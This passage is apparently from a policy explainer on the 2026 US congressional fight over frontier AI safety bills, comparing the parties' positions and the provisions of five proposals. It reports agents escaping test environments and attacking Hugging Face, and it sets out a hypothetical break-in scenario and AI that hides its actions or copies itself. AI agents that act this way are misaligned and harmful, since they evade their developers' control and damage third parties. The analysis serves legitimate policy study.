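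The details could undermine this. An understaffed agency could take six months instead of 45 days. If officials could also forbid a release, the delay would have no fixed limit, and a careless disclosure rule might give Chinese developers useful information. Deadlines and confidential reporting can address most of these problems. Some safety rules would even protect the lead, because better security makes a developer harder to steal from.

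Johnson endorsed auditors and transparency at the same press conference where he warned about China, so he did not treat the race as a reason to reject testing and disclosure. He did oppose making them compulsory. "I hope it's voluntary," he told CNBC on September 29, hours before the White House meeting produced a voluntary accord. The China argument cannot explain that preference, because an audit takes just as long whether a company volunteers for it or the law requires it. A better reason would be that a company can quickly drop a voluntary practice that proves useless, while Congress is slow to repeal anything, although a company can drop a useful practice just as quickly.

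### Thune and the Republican senators

Thune, of South Dakota, accepted the premise about China but still supported guardrails for frontier models. He told reporters on September 14 that "we are in a race with China" and that AI had a huge upside. He also said that it carried "potential consequential risks", that "Congress has a job to do", and, about frontier models, "Guardrails there make sense to me." He wanted a "light touch", however, and remarked that some people always talk in worst cases. He made these remarks on the day of Trump's posts and plainly disagreed with Trump, though he did not present it that way.

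Thune also had more experience with AI policy than most members. Kight and colleagues note that he had worked on AI legislation for years and once chaired the Commerce Committee, which handles AI in the Senate. On Saturday night he had spoken with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, about their joint bill on catastrophic risks from frontier models, which he hoped to reintroduce soon. By Tuesday he sounded less hopeful, calling the bill the "right approach" but saying "we'll see" whether it "gets any traction".

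John Barrasso of Wyoming, the Senate majority whip, said that talks were continuing but that he saw no solution "to the point that it's going to have a vote". He cited the short time available and other priorities. This was a forecast rather than an objection to guardrails, but public doubts from the leader who counts votes can help to make a vote less likely.

Ted Cruz of Texas, the Commerce Committee's chairman, was working on the same bill as Thune and Klobuchar. He wanted any federal standard to deal with what he called a "burgeoning patchwork" of state laws. He said his committee was "working hard" on a possible markup, where members amend a bill and vote on whether to send it to the full chamber. "The question is, do we get bipartisan agreement?" he asked. That depended partly on Cruz himself. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, was not part of the negotiations at the time,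 though she had given feedback in the past. She opposed a light touch, and she opposed preempting, or overriding, state laws if the federal standard was too weak.

Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who was retiring and faced no election, rejected Trump's word "hoax" but still wanted the industry to act before Congress did. He said it should start "a kind of Manhattan Project" to work out how to regulate itself, and then what it would need in order to "have a consequence if people fall outside of those regulations". Congress could write some of the results into law. Two weeks later he suggested a form of certification similar to the international standards for quality management. Tillis's plan is better than plain self-regulation because it includes a penalty, which is needed to solve the prisoner's dilemma. However, the companies would draft the standard, and they have an interest in a low one.

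Josh Hawley of Missouri went furthest of the Republicans who spoke that week. He was already investigating what he called AI's "existential risk", and he had a bill with Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, for a government testing programme. Hawley praised the administration for doing some testing informally and said he would like to "put a little more process around it and firm it up". This was a tactful way to disagree with Trump, because it presented a law as an improvement on his own officials' work. It was also a reasonable criticism of the voluntary framework, which a later official could abandon without anyone's approval. On September 29 Hawley went further and argued in *The Washington Post* for mandatory testing before a model's release.

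Other Republicans expressed alarm but did not say what they would do. ABC News' *'This Week' Transcript 9-20-26* (2026) includes a clip in which John Kennedy of Louisiana described the risk of "one of these models becoming the Terminator" as one "that we know is real". Mike Rogers, the Republican nominee for the Senate in Michigan and an ally of Trump, took a position closer to Amodei's than to the president's, saying that Amodei's essay had convinced him that "we must slow down development".

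Republican senators, who held many different views on AI regulation, met for their party's policy lunch on September 15, the day after Trump's posts. Several told Roll Call that they did not discuss the subject in depth. Some may have wanted to avoid a quarrel with Trump, but a full agenda is just as likely an explanation, because the Senate had only returned from a five-week break on Monday. Either way, they did not settle what they wanted at the lunch, and their leader was still waiting for them to agree.

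### The House Republicans

Jay Obernolte of California, the lead Republican on the FRONTIER Act, told Axios he doubted that extra weeks in session in September would be "the catalyst" for legislation. He had written the bill, which covers frontier AI, with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. He may have been right about the calendar, since some Democrats and safety advocates disliked the bill because it would override state laws for three years, and more time in session would not have removed that objection. But his answer also relieved Johnson of pressure from the House Republican with the most to gain from a longer session.

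Nathaniel Moran of Texas had joined a Democrat, Ted Lieu, on a separate bill about shutting down dangerous models. Chip Roy, also of Texas, had urged caution about the pace of AI development, though he was due to leave Congress in January. The Republicans on the House Science Committee sided with Trump. On the day of his posts they publicized their investigation into "potential foreign influence" behind opposition to data centres, and the committee's leaders, Brian Babin and Rich McCormick, reposted the message. The investigation concerned local campaigns against data centres and had no bearing on the safety of frontier models. Boudreaux judged that most Republicans in Congress worried more about too much regulation than too little and wanted industry to act first.

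### How control of the agenda turned hesitation into inaction

These Republicans said that the bill was not ready, that time was short or that the parties had not agreed. Few said that Congress should never act. Such objections are usually enough to stop a bill, because it fails if nobody schedules a vote on it.

The Speaker and other majority leaders decide which bills reach the House floor and when. A majority of members can force a vote on an ordinary bill by signing a petition, but that is slow and would have required Republicans to defy their leaders. On Wednesday, September 16, Johnson cancelled the next day's votes, CBS News reported in *House cancels votes, cutting week short before adjourning until after midterms*, and members went home. Shutt counts less than two weeks in session during August and September, followed by a seven-week break.

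The House probably left early for reasons other than AI. Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican, could have forced a vote on Thursday on impeaching Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth over the war in Iran. PBS News' *Speaker Johnson recesses House early, blocking Massie's push to impeach Hegseth* (2026) reported that the recess blocked this vote and another on releasing more of the Jeffrey Epstein files. Several House Republicans had defied Trump that week by voting to end the war, so the leaders had reason to fear further votes. They also hoped that extra weeks of campaigning would save some vulnerable members. The House left without passing the AI bills, and Johnson had already dismissed requests to stay for them.

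Lack of time is only part of the explanation, because the House could act on AI when its leaders agreed on what they wanted. In the same week, it passed the Ratepayer Protection Act, according to a list of press events from Speaker Mike Johnson's office. That bill was meant to stop data centres from raising other people's electricity bills, and Republicans were eager to show voters that they had dealt with the problem.

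Thune had similar power in the Senate, where the majority leader normally chooses which bills to call up. Most bills need 60 of the 100 votes to end debate, so he would have needed Democrats to pass one. He could have used floor time to push the Senate to act, but he did not yet have a finished bill, and Trump had all but promised to reject one. A majority leader with a crowded calendar has little reason to spend a week on a bill that is likely to be vetoed.

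On September 29, Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked for unanimous consent to pass a bill creating an AI safety board. This procedure avoids the calendar and passes a bill at once if no senator objects, but Cruz objected. He said that he shared the concerns about safety but that the bill gave too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department, and that he would prefer a role for "independent judges". He also raised the state laws and the race with China, and said that Congress must not legislate "hastily or in a closed manner".

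Cruz had a point about procedure. Warner's bill did not have a number yet, and one objection shows little about how a full vote would have gone. But the slower route Cruz preferred went through the committee he chaired, and it depended on a bill that he, Thune and Klobuchar had still not released. The House was not due back until after the election, when it would sit for two weeks in November and three in December.

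## What did Democrats demand, and where did they disagree?

Democrats wanted the House to stay in Washington and work on AI safeguards before the election, and about half of the House Democrats signed a letter asking for this. Those who spoke that week mostly agreed that voluntary promises from the companies were not enough. They disagreed on what to pass, including whether a federal law should override state laws. Bernie Sanders wanted to ban some systems that his colleagues wanted to regulate, and the sponsors of the main bills put different departments in charge.

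### The demand to cancel the recess

Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat who represents part of Silicon Valley, drafted a letter to Speaker Johnson before Trump's posts, in the week of the warnings from inside Anthropic. He wanted the House to remain in session "until Congress advances meaningful, bipartisan AI safeguards". Solender (2026) reported on the letter in *Scoop* on Friday, September 11, while Liccardo was still collecting signatures. Three other Democrats, George Whitesides of California, Lori Trahan and Ted Lieu, signed early.

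The signers said two bipartisan bills deserved debate: Trahan and Obernolte's FRONTIER Act, and Lieu and Moran's shutdown bill, the AI Kill Switch Act. They said "any other variants" would also do. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* quotes their argument that "reasonable minds may disagree" about how to regulate AI, but not about "the imperative for Congress to act". They also imagined a future history book, probably written by AI, called "Why Congress Slept". The title echoes *Why England Slept*, John F. Kennedy's 1940 book on Britain's slowness to prepare for war.

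The letter asked for a little less than the coverage suggested. CBS News described a call to delay the recess until lawmakers passed safeguards, but the letter's word was "advance", and a committee vote would arguably have met that demand. Lawmakers could realistically have held a committee vote in an extra week or two, but not passed a law through both chambers.

Boudreaux reports that James Walkinshaw of Virginia responded to Trump's Monday posts by contrasting his talk of a conspiracy with researchers' warnings "that the risks are real", and said that Johnson must keep the House in session. By Wednesday, September 16, the letter had 107 signatures, all from Democrats, according to Liccardo's press release, which Targeted News Service carried. Liccardo said that Americans needed "action, not vacation". Johnson indicated that day that he would not cancel the recess, as Stan (2026) reported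 in *Action, not vacation*.

Support had grown quickly. On August 10, Greg Casar of Texas had led only 18 members in asking Johnson for public hearings with the heads of the largest AI companies, according to his office's *Casar Leads Call For Congressional Hearings With AI CEOs* (2026). But members risk little by signing a letter, and minority parties often send letters like this one. In March, Moskowitz, Wasserman Schultz and colleagues (2026), including Liccardo, had asked for a different recess to be canceled so that the House could oversee a military operation. Democrats also stood to gain if voters saw a Republican House leave town seven weeks before an election. Still, the idea was not purely partisan. Solender noted that members of both parties had suggested keeping the House in session.

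Trahan, Lieu, Don Beyer of Virginia and Sara Jacobs of California, all members of the House AI Caucus, held their own press conference that Wednesday. Each said that voluntary self-audits by AI developers were not enough, directly contradicting Johnson's case for self-regulation. They had written to both Johnson and their own leader, Hakeem Jeffries. Beyer said that many members in both parties wanted "our leaders" to deal with the subject seriously before Congress adjourned.

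### What Jeffries asked for

Jeffries had made his main request on Sunday, September 13, the morning after Amodei's essay. ABC News' *House Democratic Leader Jeffries calls on lawmakers to 'act urgently' on AI* (2026) quotes him as wanting "decisive action now so that we can slow down", which the companies' chief executives had recently said was necessary. He promised that AI would be a high priority when House Democrats met on Tuesday. Roll Call reported that on Monday he called for "decisive congressional action immediately" and pointed to Trahan's work as an example of what his party was doing.

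The example, Trahan's bill, did not match the request for a slower pace of development. It would make large developers publish their plans for handling catastrophic risks, which might make them more careful but would not limit how fast they improve their models. Jeffries could argue that disclosure is a first step, since a government needs to know what developers are doing before it can slow them down, but he did not specify any later steps. He also stopped short of endorsing the whole bill, which some of his own members disliked.

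On Thursday, September 17, Jeffries appeared with Katherine Clark, the Democratic whip, and Pete Aguilar, who chairs the caucus. Jeffries described the attack on Hugging Face, and Clark said that AI safety was "not a Republican or Democratic issue". By then Johnson had cancelled the week's remaining votes. Jeffries's harshest reply to Trump came at the end of the month, when he called the president's rejection of federal guardrails the "height of irresponsibility" (Prior, 2026, *Hakeem Jeffries Slams Trump's Hands-Off Approach To AI Safety*).

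Senator Mark Warner said on September 14 that the companies' pledges to regulate themselves did not "meet this moment", and he urged Congress to "act this week". He did not have a bill to offer on the floor until September 29.

### Would Democrats give up state laws for a federal standard?

Democrats disagreed most over the three-year preemption of state laws on AI development, a clause in the bill that Jeffries presented as his party's work. Trahan had accepted the preemption in a bill with a Republican partner, and said in Washington on September 15 that the bill should "just be the start". Maria Cantwell opposed preemption under a weak federal standard but did not say that states must always keep their laws, so she and Trahan differed mainly over how strong a federal law must be to justify overriding them.

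Other Democrats had fought preemption without a federal standard. In November 2025, Doris Matsui, a California Democrat, opposed both a federal block on state AI laws and a plan to withhold broadband money from states that had them. She argued that this would "punish communities for insisting on reasonable safeguards" (Matsui, 2025). Trump signed his order against state AI laws the next month, so by September 2026 many Democrats had reason to see preemption as the administration's project.

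There is a serious case for the trade. One national rule is cheaper to follow than fifty, and it protects people in states that have passed no rules of their own. It is also what Republicans want most, so Democrats can seek concessions in return. Klobuchar would probably have to compromise on this to get Cruz's support for the bill she was writing with him and Thune. Londono (2026) argued in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, that a federal framework would help consumers and industry only if it was "a unifying, preemptive statute", because a patchwork is "costly, confusing, and self-defeating".

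The case against preemption starts with the fact that a company trains one model for the whole country. It can hardly run one safety programme for Californians and a laxer one for Texans, so the strictest state law tends to set the practice everywhere. California had passed a law in 2025 that already required large developers to publish safety frameworks. A federal law that demanded less, and blocked California from demanding more, would lower protection across the country. Supporters of preemption can reply that, without it, California legislators make rules for people in other states who cannot vote for them.

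The trade is riskier for Democrats because enforcement of a federal standard would depend on an administration whose president had just called the danger a hoax, while state attorneys general would no longer have their own state laws to enforce. Three years is also a long time when developers release new frontier models every few months. Congress could reduce both problems by letting states enforce the federal standard in court, or by ending the preemption early if the federal agency missed its deadlines. It could also set a federal minimum and let states go further, but Republicans would then get much less of what they wanted.

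### Regulate the most powerful models, or ban some of them?

Sanders, the Vermont independent who caucuses with the Democrats, went further than anyone in the party's leadership. In August he wrote to Altman, Amodei and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, telling them to pause development and citing their own published safety commitments. The Next Web reported that he also cited a petition signed by more than 1,100 AI lab employees. In the first days of September, he and Casar announced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence, usually understood as AI that far surpasses people at almost every intellectual task (Irwin, 2026, *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*).

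Sanders was already asking for a ban before Amodei published his essay and Trump replied to it. On September 15 he appeared at the "Pro-Human AI Assembly", the Washington event where Trahan defended her bill. Steve Bannon, Trump's former adviser, also spoke there. People on the populist right as well as the left feared advanced AI, though the two men's appearance at the same event does not show that they would support the same law.

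Lieu's position was between those of Sanders and Trahan. On the same Tuesday, he urged support for his bill, which would require powerful frontier models to have a "kill switch" and would let the government order a shutdown. He would allow developers to build such models as long as people could shut the models down.

Sanders's position follows if attempts to control a system are likely to fail, because a ban would keep anyone from building it. An off switch works only if somebody notices the problem in time and the system is still on machines its developer controls. A switch might have stopped the agents that attacked Hugging Face, but only after someone at OpenAI saw what they were doing. If a future system could hide its actions or copy itself elsewhere, neither a switch nor a published safety plan would help much.

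A ban is hard to write because legislators must define superintelligence before it exists, and a definition broad enough to be safe may also cover useful systems. A ban in one country also does not bind developers in another. That matters less if the United States and China reach an agreement, and some Democrats asked for one. Late in September, Cantwell and 16 colleagues called on Trump to negotiate formal guardrails and global standards for frontier AI with Xi, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*. This was a sensible reply to Republicans who cited the race with China, because an agreement would remove their reason for inaction, but only Trump could carry out the request.

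A law could also combine regulation and prohibition by requiring tests of every frontier model and forbidding the release, or even the further training, of any that failed. Democrats would then have to agree on what counts as failure, a narrower dispute than whether to regulate or ban.

### Which department should be in charge?

Trahan wanted the Commerce Department to be responsible for AI safety, "out in the open where the public can see it", not "buried inside the national security apparatus". Lieu's bill gave the shutdown power to the Department of Homeland Security. Blumenthal and Hawley's testing programme would belong to the Energy Department and cover dangers including loss of control.

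There are reasons to choose each department. Commerce already had a center that tested AI models. Energy runs national laboratories with powerful computers and long experience of secret and dangerous work. Homeland Security contains the federal cybersecurity agency, which would be involved anyway if an AI system attacked computer networks. Congress could divide the work, with one department writing standards, another testing and a third ordering shutdowns. Developers would then have to deal with three departments, and Congress would have to decide whose judgment counted when they disagreed.

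Trahan was right to object to secrecy, because the administration had refused to publish its voluntary review framework. But some test results should stay secret, because a detailed account of how a model breaks into computers would help criminals do the same. The public needs to know only which tests a model must pass and whether it passed them.

All three departments answered to Trump. If a law only allowed them to act, the decision would rest with officials serving a president who opposed new guardrails, so Democrats had more to gain from firm duties and deadlines than from choosing the right department. They also had to consider that a shutdown power could give the White House another way to punish companies that displeased it. The Pentagon had already punished Anthropic for keeping limits on the use of its AI. Lieu could answer that the administration had shown in June that it could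 force models off the market without his bill. A statute with clear criteria and a right of appeal might restrain that power.

Cantwell put more weight on independent testing. In her Senate speech on September 15, she called for "strong federal standards" along with "independent testing and real safeguards", and asked colleagues to stop saying that "the industry can do what it wants". Schlosser (2026), in *Sen. Maria Cantwell warns of autonomous AI 'swarms'*, reported the same day that Cantwell thought Congress had "lost three years" on independent safety testing. She offered no bill of her own with the speech.

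### What the minority could force

Democrats had no procedure for forcing action on most of these demands. Johnson could ignore Liccardo's letter, however many members signed it, because the majority sets the House calendar. The minority also cannot call a committee hearing or issue a subpoena by itself. In August, The Next Web counted the responses to the summer's AI incidents and found several letters and a shutdown bill with no prospects, but no hearing, subpoena or rule.

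The House minority's best tool for an ordinary bill is a discharge petition, which can force a vote with 218 signatures. This was a real option in 2026. Axios' *Hill Leaders* reported in May that a petition for a bill on union negotiations had become the eighth of that Congress to reach 218. Its signers were 211 Democrats and seven Republicans. Trahan and Lieu each already had a Republican partner, so six more Republicans might have been enough if all 211 Democrats had signed.

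But a petition could not have met the demand for a vote that week. Even the union petition, which was unusually quick, took a month. Under House rules, a bill must spend 30 legislative days in committee before a petition can take effect, and the House must wait another seven after the last signature. Democrats who opposed preemption might also have refused to sign a petition for Trahan's bill.

House rules let Democrats force faster votes on a few subjects, such as impeachment and war powers, but not on an AI safety bill. The Washington Examiner's *House GOP faces growing legislative backlog ahead of midterms* counted three of these forced votes in one week when the House sat for only two days. Because the Republican majority was so thin, Democrats could also sometimes block the procedural votes that bring other bills to the floor. But on September 1 two Democrats helped Republicans win one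 of these procedural votes, according to Semafor's *House Republicans may stick around* (2026). Even if Democrats had all voted together, they would only have stopped Johnson's bills, and he might have responded by sending everyone home sooner.

Senate Democrats could block legislation but had little power to pass it. Republicans needed some Democratic votes to reach 60 for legislation such as the annual defense policy bill, so Democrats could ask for AI provisions in return. That negotiation would be slow, and Republicans could use the same bill to preempt state AI laws. Warner tried a faster route, unanimous consent, but Cruz objected, and one objection was enough to block it.

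Overriding a Trump veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, which means 290 votes in a full House. The 211 Democrats who signed the union petition would have needed 79 Republicans to join them.

Klobuchar's work with Thune had better prospects in the Senate than louder demands did, because Thune controlled the floor. Aides said the two were building on an AI innovation and accountability bill that they had moved out of committee in the previous Congress. But they had not released the new text, so nobody else could judge or support it. Trahan, Lieu and Blumenthal had bills with Republican sponsors but no scheduled votes. Jeffries called for slowing down and Warner called for action within the week, but neither call came with a legislative text or a procedure.

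### The charge that Democrats had no plan

Benson (2026), in *Jeffries demands Congress rush to regulate AI*, attacked Jeffries after his Sunday interview for failing to name any legislation or concrete step. Benson wrote for a partisan conservative site, but ABC News's account of the interview does not contradict him on that point. The charge was unfair to the party as a whole, because Liccardo had named two bills in a letter two days earlier, and Jeffries himself mentioned Trahan's work on Monday.

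Democrats had made a more careful version of the same criticism themselves. In March the Congressional Labor Caucus (2026) wrote that "Democrats must present a unified and coherent vision" on AI, one that would protect workers. Jeffries had created a commission, led by Lieu, Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey and Valerie Foushee of North Carolina, that might have produced such a vision. It first met with him in January, according to *Jeffries to meet with new House Dem AI commission* (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, 2026). The Revolving Door Project (2026), a watchdog group, complained that month that he had chosen members with close ties to big technology companies. On September 15 Roll Call judged that neither party had united around a legislative plan.

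Trahan replied for the party the next day: "We have legislative proposals ready. We just need the willpower to move them forward." Her claim had support, since Rep. Lofgren's office had listed ten AI bills in June that had passed committee and were awaiting House action. One dealt with reporting flaws in AI systems. Others, judging by their titles, were about education, the workforce or federal data, so passing all ten would still not have produced general rules for frontier models. Boudreaux (2026), in *Congress sluggish on federal AI framework*, found in August that no such framework had got out of committee in either chamber.

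Democrats turned proposals down too. Boudreaux also reported that six lawmakers had introduced a bipartisan proposal in June as a starting point, and that leaders of both parties had responded coolly because they wanted something more robust. The Democrats' own House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy said it did not support what was probably the same draft, which it thought could not "serve as the basis for productive dialogue". The commission said that unions, companies and civil society groups shared its view, and it may have been right about the text, but its members had not produced an agreed alternative by the end of the summer.

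Democrats' lack of a single plan hurt them more when they asked the House to stay in session than when they sought to pass legislation. Johnson had said he would schedule a vote "if we had a solution", and the 107 signers had not told him which solution they would vote for. A minority party cannot pass a bill alone, and several bills with Republican sponsors give it more chances of a deal than one bill with none.

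Cantwell published a fuller answer on October 7, three weeks after the House had left. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) describes six principles to guide Congress and the executive branch. Krishnan (2026), in *Sen. Cantwell Unveils Six-Point Plan to Govern Frontier AI*, summarized them as new rules on safety, testing and disclosure, while Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) emphasized the government's role in testing. Her plan was the broadest from a leading Democrat that autumn, but she had not yet turned its principles into a bill.

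## What would the competing AI safety bills have done?

Of the five main proposals in autumn 2026, Hawley and Blumenthal's would have had the government test frontier models before release. Obernolte and Trahan wanted developers to publish safety plans and submit to audits, and Lieu and Moran wanted a reliable way to switch off a dangerous model. Thune and Klobuchar were negotiating a general duty to take reasonable precautions. Sanders and Casar would have banned superintelligence and paused advanced AI development. None of the five had become law by early December 2026, and Thune and Klobuchar had apparently not released a text.

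| Bill | Who is covered | Main duties | Enforcement and penalties | State laws | Status, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Obernolte-Trahan) | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with heavier duties for bigger companies | Public safety plans, yearly audits, incident reports within 72 hours | Commerce Department and federal and state attorneys general; up to $1 million a day per violation, or $10 million for defying an emergency order | Blocks state rules on three subjects, with no end date | Introduced July 2026; no vote reported |
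| AI Risk Evaluation Act (Hawley-Blumenthal) | Anyone who builds, owns or substantially modifies a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Take part in government testing, or do not release the model | Energy Department runs the tests; at least $1 million a day | No preemption | Introduced September 2025; no vote reported |
| AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu-Moran) | Companies earning at least $500 million a year from a system that took over $100 million of computing to develop | Keep the ability to shut the system down; report incidents within 15 days | Homeland Security; up to $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an order | No preemption of safety laws | Introduced July 2026; no vote reported |
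| Thune-Klobuchar draft | AI developers; thresholds not public | Take reasonable precautions against harm | Commerce secretary could demand proof; penalties not public | Would reportedly override state AI laws | No text released; talks stalled in September |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders-Casar) | Any person or company | No superintelligence; a pause on advanced development until a new agency has set rules | New cabinet-level agency; "corporate death penalty" and up to 20 years in prison | Not mentioned in the sponsors' summary | Introduced September 2026; no vote reported |

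### What each bill would require

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the longest of the published texts, sorts developers into three tiers. Any company that uses more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train a general-purpose model would have to publish a report on each new model at release and tell the Commerce Department about serious incidents. A company with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and hire an outside auditor every year. A company with more than $5 billion in revenue and more than $10 billion in spending would also need a licensed "independent verification organization", which would report to the government at least every six months.

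An auditor would check whether the company followed its own plan, even a weak one, while a verifier would judge whether the plan is good enough, meaning that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill defines that risk as a foreseeable chance that one incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or destroys more than $1 billion of property. A model with enormous expected benefits could therefore pass despite a considerable catastrophic risk.

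The Commerce secretary could also suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last at most 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only after finding again that the danger existed. No other official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That clause would have limited improvised action like the administration's against Anthropic in June, but only if officials cited such a risk. They could still have used export controls against a lesser danger.

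Hawley and Blumenthal's much shorter bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025), would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up a programme of classified tests, including attacks by expert "red teams" that try to make a model misbehave. The tests would estimate how likely a model is to cause several kinds of harm, including loss of control and "scheming", or deceiving the people who run it. Developers would have to hand over code, training data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) if the department asked. Within 360 days the department would recommend permanent rules to Congress, and the programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

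The bill would forbid anyone to release a model without taking part in the programme, but it would not require the model to pass. A developer that cooperated fully could legally release a model even after receiving an alarming report. The report would go to the developer, while Congress would get the department's summary and analysis of the test results, updated at least once a year.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) mainly covers the response after something goes wrong. Companies would have to be able to stop a model from running, cut off some or all users, and shut down the whole system. The Homeland Security secretary could order a proportionate response, up to a full shutdown, after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours but would have to obey the order in the meantime. If the department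 did not answer within five days, the order would stand, and the company could go to a federal appeals court.

The public details of the Thune-Klobuchar draft come from leaks. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) cited a Senate aide and a lobbyist, who described a "duty of care" under which the Commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that the negotiators also wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models. That would go well beyond the two senators' earlier bill. *Thune, Klobuchar Lead Commerce Committee Colleagues in Introducing Bipartisan AI Bill* (Office of Sen. John Thune, 2023) presented that bill as a framework for transparency and accountability in the "highest-impact applications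 of AI".

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's one-page summary of their bill, defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or could easily be modified to do so. The definition also covers AI that could plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity", for example by overthrowing the US government. A new cabinet-level agency would monitor frontier models at every stage, supervise the removal of dangerous abilities and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. Development of advanced AI would stop until the agency was running and had written its rules. The summary compares the bill's prison terms to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

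The fines vary widely in how strongly they would deter a large developer. For a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue, a fine of $1 million a day would come to about 0.7 percent of revenue over a year, which the company might treat as a cost of doing business. The fine of $20 million a day for defying a shutdown order would come to almost 15 percent. Hawley and Blumenthal's $1 million is a minimum, so a court could impose more. The FRONTIER Act would also allow prison sentences of up to ten years for anyone who wilfully breaks an emergency order.

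### An agent break-in, bill by bill

Suppose a developer large enough to fall under every bill is testing several hundred agents built on an unreleased model. The agents get out of the test environment and break into another company's servers, as in the attack on Hugging Face in July. They cause $30 million in damage and injure nobody, and the developer's staff notice two days later. Assume the bill in question is already in force and officials have written the necessary regulations.

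Before the test, the FRONTIER Act would have required the developer to publish a plan explaining how it decides whether to use a model internally and how it responds to incidents. Its verifier would have examined internal use, and the developer would have sent the government a summary of internal risks about every three months. The Act would not have required anyone to approve the test. Under Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, the Energy Department could have tried the same kind of attack first and recommended ways to contain the agents. But the developer could have run the test without waiting, because the bill restricts only release outside the company. Lieu and Moran would have required a working off switch. The Thune-Klobuchar duty might have required better isolation of the test network, depending on what "reasonable" means.

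Only Sanders and Casar's bill might have prevented the test. The developer might not have been allowed to build the model if the pause had still been in force. After the pause, the new agency would already have been watching for this problem, because the sponsors' summary lists "conducting unauthorized cyberattacks" as an ability to remove.

**During the break-in.** The government could not have helped while it was unaware of the break-in, and none of the three bills with a published text provides for officials to watch agents in real time. Once the staff noticed, the Kill Switch Act would have ensured that they could stop the agents, though it does not require a company to use the switch unless the government orders it. The FRONTIER Act's emergency power would have been hard to use because the $30 million in damage was far below the $1 billion threshold. The Commerce secretary would have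 had to find that the agents were likely to do something much worse. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill contains no shutdown power. The Thune-Klobuchar draft reportedly includes a power to block models, but it may apply only to their release.

The FRONTIER Act has the clearest rule for what would have followed the break-in. It counts loss of control as a "critical safety incident" however small the damage, so the developer would have had to report it within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had happened. The bill exempts an evaluation only if it was designed to provoke deception. After the report, the Commerce Department could have ordered a new assessment. But the report would be confidential, Congress and the president would get only an anonymized annual summary of such incidents, and the bill does not require the developer to tell the company that was hacked.

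Under the Kill Switch Act, the developer might not have had to report at all. The bill defines a covered incident as one that happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and its definition of loss of control repeats the exclusion. The developer's lawyers would argue that the agents were in a structured test. The government would reply that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, which these agents had left. The damage is also below the $100 million at which unintended harm alone becomes a covered incident. And because the bill covers systems that a company sells to others, an unreleased model may fall outside it unless the department widens the definition by regulation.

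This exclusion is a serious gap in a bill that its sponsors promote as an answer to rogue agents. The gap is probably an accident of timing, since the text carries a print date of July 13 and Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) dated the OpenAI escape to the week before the bill's introduction on July 23. The exclusion has a sensible purpose, because a company should not have to report every time it provokes bad behaviour in a sealed laboratory. Congress could keep that purpose by exempting a test only while its effects stay inside the test environment.

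Hawley and Blumenthal's bill does not require developers to report incidents, but the developer would have had to answer the Energy Department's questions or not release the model. The Thune-Klobuchar draft would have let the Commerce secretary ask for proof that the developer's precautions were reasonable. The agency proposed by Sanders and Casar would have supervised the removal of the model's hacking ability, or the destruction of the model if it met the definition of superintelligence. Their bill's prison terms would not have applied to the break-in, because they punish only violations of the ban or the pause.

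The bills cover different stages, so Congress might want to pass more than one. But the two House bills would conflict without an amendment. Under the FRONTIER Act, another law can restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk only if that law expressly refers to the act's emergency section. The Kill Switch Act does not, so a company could argue that Homeland Security had no authority to shut down its model in the most dangerous cases.

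### What would happen to state laws?

The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, is the only one of the published texts that would preempt state AI safety laws. Its preemption has no expiry date but blocks less than an earlier discussion draft would have. Much of the September debate misdescribed it. Roll Call reported that month that the act would override state laws on AI development for three years, which was true of the earlier draft. Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues released that draft, the 269-page Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, in June, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Its preemption would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed it, as DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explained, and would have spared laws of general application and rules on how people use AI after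 its release.

States could not impose new duties on AI developers for disclosing catastrophic risks, undergoing outside audits and verification, or reporting incidents. They could still protect children, regulate the companies and people who use AI, and set terms for their own purchases. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the laws this restriction targets. A state could not make a developer get a certificate before releasing a model. It could arguably still require an off switch, because that falls outside the three restricted areas.

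The bill addresses one worry about replacing state laws with a federal standard, because state attorneys general who opt in could sue under the federal law. But if the US attorney general sued first, state attorneys general could not sue over the same violations while that case was pending.

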